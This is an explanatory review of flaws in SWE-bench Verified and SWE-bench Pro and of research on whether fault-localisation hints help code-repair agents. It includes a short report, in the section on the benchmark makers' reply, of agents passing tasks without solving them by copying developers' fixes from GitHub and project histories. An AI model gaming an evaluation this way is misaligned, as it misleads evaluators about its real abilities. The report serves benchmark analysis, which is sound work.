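The name `get_annotation` doesn't appear in the issue. An agent's repair could read the type hints correctly using a function with another name, or no new function, and Python would still stop at this line with an ImportError. None of the tests in the file would run, including any that check features the agent didn't touch.

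Like the localiser that was given only `rota.py`, the agent is missing information it needs. Whether its patch passes depends on a name in a file it can't open. It can guess the name, perhaps from similar functions nearby, or reproduce it from training.

### The February 2026 audit

The Pyreverse task comes from an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove this kind of problem. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

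For the audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation, as in the Pyreverse task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't ask for.
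- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The tests for the SymPy task `sympy-18199`, for example, check unrequested behaviour. The developers' patch fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%.

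OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so these results show that contamination exists but not how much it affected scores.

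Contamination can partly offset the effect of unfair tests on a model's score, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix may reproduce details that the tests require but the issue doesn't state. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

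The same question applies to later scores. *Vibe Coding* reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 Verified tasks, the model failed 25, so it must have resolved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized some fixes and guessed other details from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have overestimated the difficulty of some tasks.

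OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It sells coding models, so it has a stake in which benchmarks people use, but here it was criticising its own benchmark and model. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published no task-by-task labels, which is a harder problem for outsiders.

### How many tests are too strict?

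In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked every task in both benchmarks and released their data. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable repair would pass the fail-to-pass tests. The models saw the task description and the tests but not the repository. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as too strict only if both models judged it so.

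On test cases with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The 30 best public submissions to Verified resolved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of its other tasks.

That gap alone doesn't prove the tests are unfair, since the flagged tasks might be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests, and they checked that the new versions still failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix. They then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed.

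Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When Claude had to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case. So probably fewer than 61% of the 2,186 patches are correct.

In one task, the issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires a cache folder instead. None of the 30 submissions resolved this task, but all 30 passed a loosened version of the test, and at least one used the location given in the issue. The loosened version is too lenient, however, because it would accept a temporary folder such as `/tmp/pylint`.

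If all the newly passing patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank. The best submission had resolved 396 tasks, so small differences near the top of that leaderboard are weak evidence that one submission is better than another.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the developers' tests as "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a correct patch must pass them, but a patch that passes may still be wrong. The Pyreverse task shows that a correct patch can fail the developers' tests, but there is good evidence that wrong patches can pass them. The SWE-ABS project added tests for code that the originals didn't reach, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected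 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because it is hard to write tests that accept every good repair and reject every bad one. SWE-ABS inspected its new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on behaviour specific to the developers' patch. It revised or removed those tests before calculating the 20% figure.

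### The July 2026 audit

SWE-bench Pro tries to avoid hidden names by listing them in each task's instruction, which includes a requirements section and a description of new functions and classes. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, reprints one such instruction, which is 6,008 characters long and has about 39 code symbols. The instruction gives the name, inputs, outputs and file location of a function, `fetch_google_book`.

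An agent that follows this instruction won't fail because of an unexpected name. But it also doesn't have to find that file, so resolving the task is weaker evidence that it can search a repository. Some original SWE-bench issues even contain the complete solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a review of 251 patches from an early agent, which found this in 32.67% of cases.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, reports a check of 100 random tasks, done partly by Claude. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the required feature. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests wrongly required the program to return false when checking whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

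In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

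The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The main flaws were overly strict tests, instructions that left out something the tests required, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with the agents' 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

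The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a score of 80.3% must include some of them. A model can pass a broken task because weak tests accept incomplete repairs, or because it remembers or guesses a detail the task doesn't state. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

### The makers' reply

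Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, answered with a revised version in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) largely accept the criticism in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. In 247 of the 480, the main problem was the grading set-up, for example a script that ran far more tests than it needed. Another 21 had miscellaneous edits or removals. The remaining 212, or 29% of the original set, had flaws in their instructions or tests. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two groups may not have counted the same tasks.

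In 141 tasks, the largest group of instruction and test flaws, the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instruction never mentioned. Dan and colleagues usually added the missing fact to the instruction and left the test alone. They dropped the task if the test depended on how the developers had written their patch. For each corrected instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch wrote a solution from the new text. The correction stayed only if that solution passed.

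These small additions had a large effect. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac, and they reported `Sample.app` where the test expected `Sample`. No system had solved it, but all five tested systems did after the instruction mentioned removing the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues followed 18 tasks that every system had failed before the instructions changed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them.

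The new version also cuts off internet access and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the repository, because some agents had passed without solving the task. In an earlier round, one model copied the developers' solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of those after the researchers blocked the site. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from project histories.

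### Scores in late 2026

Language models can now solve nearly all the tasks in public benchmarks that have been corrected. Claude Opus 5 resolved 638 of the 642 tasks in the revised SWE-bench Pro (99.4%), and 98.0% of the 51 hardest. The overall score is probably slightly too high, because Dan and colleagues used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find tasks that needed repair or removal. The projects and their fixes are also older than the models, so the models may remember some of the fixes from training.

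Scores are much lower on newer benchmarks with private code or larger changes. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 appear on the revised SWE-bench Pro and on two of these newer sets:

| Benchmark | Best score | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, all tasks | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, hardest tasks | 98.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 42.8% | 17.7% |
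| Real-SWE | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 33.8% | 18.8% |

Kimi K3 slightly outscores GPT-6 Astra on the full SWE-bench Pro set but scores only about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on the other two benchmarks. A high score on public tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a good result elsewhere.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks written by the maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each. The developers' solutions change 67% more files on average than those in the previous version. Each patch is scored against a list of criteria and gets zero if it fails any of the mandatory ones. Some of these are design requirements, so a working repair can get zero, and a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that 45.5% of the tasks were resolved, as it would on SWE-bench. One type of criterion is useful for cross-file faults because it checks whether an agent told about a bug in one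 place also fixes the same bug in another. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and ranks its own SWE-2 model, which scored 23.9%.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. In one task, which resembles the sales tax example, every invoice is going out without tax, and the agent has to fix the code so that each business charges the right amount. The instruction describes the business rules but names no source file. Some businesses set their own rate, some get it from an outside service, and some charge nothing, so the repair takes much more than correcting an import.

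Real-SWE has only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each. The best score is 31 successes in 80 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra had 27, so the results on one task could easily change the ranking. The code is private, so outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair.

Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, addresses the problem of hidden names differently. In its feature tasks, an AI agent reads the submitted patch and adapts the tests to it, following experts' instructions. A test could then call the function in the patch, whatever its name. The task instructions can therefore be much shorter. The example on Snorkel AI's page has 639 characters and no code symbols. The best listed score is 24.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8, but a patch must also meet code quality standards to pass, so more than 24.0% of the model's patches may have worked.

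These benchmarks differ from SWE-bench Pro in several ways, including the length of the instructions, the size of the changes and the strictness of the grading, so the lower scores can't be attributed to private code or multi-file changes alone.

The scores in the table don't separate import faults from other faults or show how many tasks involved one. If five of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified involved import faults, a system could fail all five and score 99%.

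## Does finding the right place lead to a working fix?

A system that never reaches the faulty code can rarely repair it, but pointing a system to that code often helps less than expected. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) found in *Loc2Repair* that naming the right files raised the share of tasks resolved by about eight percentage points, but Shi and colleagues found that hints from six localisers barely changed that share or slightly lowered it. Chen, Lao and colleagues found that a model allowed to edit only one function almost always failed if that function was the wrong one.

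### File hints that helped

Al Awad and Ivanov ran three repair models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line. Each model tried every task four times: once without hints, once with files suggested by each of two small localisers, and once with the gold files. The prompt presented the files as good starting points, but the agent could read and edit anything in the repository.

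| Repair model | No hints | Files from Qwen4B | Files from Gemma4E4B | Gold files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 53.4% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| All three | 44.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |

Every kind of hint helped every model, though some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The suggested files helped even though the localisers ranked a gold file first in only 61% to 65% of tasks.

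Even when given the gold files, the three models each failed on 196 to 267 of the 500 tasks. In total, providing these files turned 230 failures into successes but also 114 successes into failures. A correct hint shouldn't cause failures that often, so many of the 114 probably come from random variation between runs.

### File hints that didn't help

Shi and colleagues also used mini-SWE-agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They tested three localisers, including LocAgent and CoSIL, on SWE-bench Verified, and three others on the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J. They ran each model with and without each localiser's hints, which gave 18 comparisons from 16,248 runs.

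The hints changed the success rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and it fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. No single change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The hints may have done slight harm, but the 17 falls are not independent evidence of it, because each set of runs without hints served as the baseline for three comparisons. A single baseline that was high by chance could account for three of the falls.

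The agents usually reached the right file without hints, opening a gold file in at least 88.6% of cases. With hints, they opened one in at least 87.1% of cases and reached it up to two steps sooner on average.

Shi and colleagues read 40 of the runs without hints to see how the agents looked for the fault. In 30, the agent searched for a name that appeared in the bug report or failing test. In seven it opened a file that the report pointed to, and in three it guessed a class name from the name of a test. The agents usually went on to read tests, follow calls or inspect other code, and in 13 runs they switched to a different suspected location.

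Hints usually reduced the number of tokens used for repair, but total token use, including the localiser's, rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, LocAgent's hints cut the tokens that GPT-5.6 Luna used for repair by 11%, but the total including LocAgent's own tokens rose by 32%.

### When a model can edit only one function

Chen and colleagues tested a much stricter set-up on SWE-bench Lite, in which a localiser picked one function and the repair model could rewrite only that function. In the table, a function counts as correct if the developers changed it.

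| Repair model | Resolved with the correct function | Resolved with a wrong function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 23 of 90 (26%) | 1 of 176 (0.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 85 (24%) | 0 of 172 (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 68 (25%) | 1 of 136 (0.7%) |

The design makes a large gap almost inevitable, because a model can't correct code it isn't allowed to edit. If it can edit only the wrong function, it can succeed only if a workaround there happens to pass the tests. Even with the correct function, about three quarters of the attempts failed.

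In a separate test, Qwen3-14B received the localiser's top-ranked file and chose where to edit. It resolved 18 of 67 cases (27%) in which the localiser had also picked a correct function, and 15 of 117 (13%) in which it hadn't. The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point difference runs from −1.2 to 29.7 points, so the true difference could be zero.

The researchers later corrected an error in the program that scored the functions. When they regrouped the same repair attempts using the corrected labels, the difference shrank to three points, with an interval from about −12 to 17. The test therefore can't show whether finding the right function matters once a model has the whole file.

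Neither test assigned correct and wrong functions at random, so bugs that are easy to locate may simply be easier to repair. For 16 issues in the whole-file test, one localiser picked a correct function and the other didn't. Qwen3-14B resolved two of these issues in both attempts and the other 14 in neither, so finding the right function made no difference in this small sample.

### Freedom to search

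How much a hint about the fault's location matters depends partly on what the repair system can do without it. A model that can edit only one function cannot recover if that function is the wrong one, but an agent with access to the whole repository can ignore a bad hint and keep looking.

Systems that follow fixed steps fall between these extremes. Replacing the localiser in Agentless with *BLAgent* raised the number of SWE-bench Lite tasks resolved at least once in three runs from 106 to 136 out of 300. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Agentless and two other repair systems the exact files and lines that the developers had changed. All three improved, but each still resolved fewer than half of the tasks. A model with no search can gain far more. GPT-5-mini, for example, resolved very few tasks until it received the files that the developers had changed.

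Being free to search helps a model little if it can't work well as an agent. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B as an agent on the 105 issues from their whole-file test. It resolved three and produced no patch for 84. In a different agent set-up, gpt-6.1-sol resolved 80 of the same issues.

The benefit of suggesting where a fault lies can also go undetected when the repair model is weak. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B three suggested functions along with the full text of a file, it named a correct function in 51% of cases, up from 44% without the suggestions. But when it wrote patches, it resolved five of 262 cases without the suggestions and four with them. The benchmark couldn't apply about a third of the patches because they were malformed, so the test had little chance of detecting any benefit from better localisation.

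### True and predicted locations

The accuracy of the hints doesn't explain why Al Awad and Ivanov found a benefit and Shi and colleagues didn't. Imperfect hints raised the models' success rates by 6.6 to 9.2 points in the first study, while even the gold files raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 0.8 points in the second. These results come from the same 500 tasks and the same agent program.

Wrong hints can still lower a model's success rate. On the 106 SWE-bench Verified tasks for which a localiser called OrcaLoca suggested no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. There was no comparable gain when the first suggested location was correct, with success rates changing by −2.6 to +1.7 percentage points across the 18 comparisons.

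One reason is that localisers tend to give accurate hints for bugs that agents can already fix without them. Working without hints, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 79.2% of the Java bugs for which the localiser AutoFL ranked a correct function first, but only 63.0% of those for which AutoFL found no correct function.

Models also differ in how well they recover from wrong file suggestions. Shi and colleagues studied cases where every suggested file was wrong and the agent began with one of them. On Defects4J, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-v4 Flash reached a gold file in 82% to 95% of these cases, depending on the localiser. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 35% to 49%.

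### Stronger and weaker models

Differences between the repair models are a better explanation. Al Awad and Ivanov's models resolved 37% to 53% of the tasks without hints, while GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 73%. A model that already finds nearly every gold file has little to gain from being told which file it is.

Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, found a similar pattern. Their localiser outputs the lines to change, an explanation of the likely cause and a suggested solution. With this output, the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, up from 44.7%. The larger Qwen3-Coder-480B stayed at 63.0%, though it used 66% fewer tokens to locate the faults. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored four to five percentage points lower with the localiser's output.

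But model strength can't be the whole explanation. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resolved about 58% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, not far above Qwen3.5's 53%. Hints from localisers changed Gemini's success rate by less than one percentage point in either direction but raised Qwen3.5's by four to five points.

The time limit may account for some of the remaining difference. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as a failure if it produced no patch within 30 minutes, and the average run without hints took 11 to 16 minutes, depending on the model. The gold files shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes, so some agents may have succeeded with them only because they finished in time. Shi and colleagues instead limited each run to $3 and 250 steps. The hints also differed, with Al Awad and Ivanov supplying only file names and Shi and colleagues passing on each localiser's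 complete list, which often mixed correct and incorrect locations.

Random variation also matters, because both studies ran each set-up only once per task. When Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) repeated identical runs on 300 tasks in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, the number resolved varied by up to seven, or 2.3 percentage points. A gain of 0.4 or 0.8 points could easily be chance. The eight-point gain from gold files, averaged over 1,500 pairs of attempts, is much harder to attribute to chance.

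### Clues in the bug report

Agents often start from names in the bug report, so a hint should help more when the report contains fewer names. To test this, Shi and colleagues had an agent rewrite all 500 SWE-bench Verified reports to remove direct clues to the fault's location while keeping the description of the problem.

They then gave GPT-5.6 Luna different kinds of correct information: the gold files, the functions or other named pieces of code that the developers changed, a description of the bug's cause, or both the function names and the cause. They repeated the test on 480 SWE-bench Multimodal tasks and 221 bugs from SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the share of tasks resolved.

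| Information supplied | Verified, original reports | Verified, clues removed | Multimodal | Pro bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| Gold files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Functions to change | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Functions and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

Removing the clues lowered the success rate by five points, and naming the gold files then raised it by four. Shi and colleagues suggest calling a localiser only when it is likely to be needed, such as when a report has few clues or an agent is struggling to find the code. Even without clues or hints, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 68.4% of the tasks, so it could often find the fault from a description of the program's behaviour.

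Knowing the cause helped more than knowing the location on every set except the Pro bugs. Knowing both worked best on both versions of Verified and on Multimodal.

These results probably overstate what a real localiser could achieve by explaining a bug, because the agent that wrote the descriptions of the causes had seen the developers' patch. It was told to leave out the location and the fix, but an accurate description of a cause can make the fix obvious. The agent that rewrote the reports to remove clues had also seen the patch. That may be why GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on the rewritten reports than on the originals when it had both kinds of help, although the gap is only seven tasks and could be chance.

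### Explaining the failure

Smytzek and colleagues built FORECAST, a system that produces a diagnosis without seeing the fix. It compares passing and failing test runs and lists up to ten differences in the order they occur, such as a condition that holds only in the failing runs or a function called only in those runs. It then adds this list to the bug report.

The researchers tested five repair systems on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the systems resolved an average of 48.5% of the tasks without the diagnoses and 70.9% with them. With Qwen3.5 27B, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. When the researchers cut the diagnoses down to a list of locations, most of the gain disappeared.

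A diagnosis could help without naming the right file. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gain was 23.7 points when the diagnosis named a file that the developers had changed and 20.7 points when it didn't. Knowing how the program went wrong apparently helped the agents find the fault themselves.

However, FORECAST makes its diagnoses from the benchmark's hidden tests, which also decide whether a repair counts as resolved. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave mini-SWE-agent the failing tests and their output instead of a diagnosis. With Qwen3.5, this produced about 40% of the gain, so access to the tests explains only part of the improvement. A programmer with only a bug report would first have to write a test that reproduces the problem.

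A wrong explanation can also mislead an agent. Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade SHERLOC's explanations against the developers' patches. On tasks with good explanations, adding them raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's success rate from 74.8% to 80.4%. On the other tasks, adding the explanations lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. As with Shi and colleagues' location hints, the explanations helped most on tasks that the agent could often solve alone.

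### Fixes that span several files

There is only weak evidence that location hints help more when a fix involves several files, even though an agent then has more places to find. The 221 Pro bugs required changes to 3.85 files on average, and 82.8% of them involved more than one. GPT-5.6 Luna's results ranged only from 111 bugs resolved with no help to 119 when it was given the functions to change. Adding the cause of the bug did not increase the number resolved any further.

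Larger repairs may be harder to write. SWE-bench Pro's instructions also name some of the functions and files involved, so a hint adds less information. And if these bugs include tasks with the flaws OpenAI found in its audit, a correct repair could fail an unfair test with or without a hint.

Tamoyan and colleagues report a gain from 26.8% to 32.4% on the 71 SWE-bench Verified tasks that involve changing more than one file. That is only four more tasks, so it doesn't settle the question either.

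Finding the right files may not be enough. In 371 tasks, SHERLOC identified exactly the gold files. Repair agents resolved 82.5% of these tasks where its suggested lines covered all the code that had to change, and 59.9% of those where the lines missed some of it. Small fixes are easier to cover and probably easier to make, so better localisation may not explain the whole gap. *The Recall Trap* (2026) discusses an extreme case, in which a model receives part of the right file but none of the lines that need changing.

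### What this suggests for wrong imports

None of these experiments has separate results for import faults, so applying their findings to wrong imports is an inference. Whether they apply also depends on the kind of import fault. For a misspelt name, the error message usually gives the file and line, so a separate localiser would probably add more work than it saved.

The sales tax program, in which `pricing.py` imports `net` instead of `gross`, is a harder case. A system that can edit only one existing function can't correct the import, because `pricing.py` has no functions. It might pass the invoice test by importing `gross` inside `amount_due`, but any other file that used `total` from `pricing.py` would still get the wrong amount.

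An agent that can search and run code should need less help, because it can use Python to find where `total` comes from. Telling a strong agent to open `pricing.py` would probably save it a few steps but seldom change whether the repair succeeds.

The hint should matter more if the customer writes only "you undercharged me", which gives the agent no useful name to search for. In the closest comparison, Shi and colleagues' rewritten reports, the benefit of naming the gold files rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points. A report that points strongly to `invoice.py` is more like a wrong hint. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-v4 Flash usually recovered from wrong hints, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite often didn't. Recovery should be easier in this example because the wrong file contains an import that leads towards the fault.

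An explanation of the failure might help more than a file name. Processing an order with one item calls `net`, while processing an empty order doesn't, so a system like FORECAST could report that call without mentioning `pricing.py`. An agent that has the information that invoices should include tax would then have good reason to look for the code that made the call.

Researchers could test these predictions by collecting real import faults and sorting them by how many files separate the failure from the fault. They could then run the same agents with no help, with the correct file, and with a description of the cause. If the inference is right, the correct file should help most when the fault is far from the failure and the report gives few clues.
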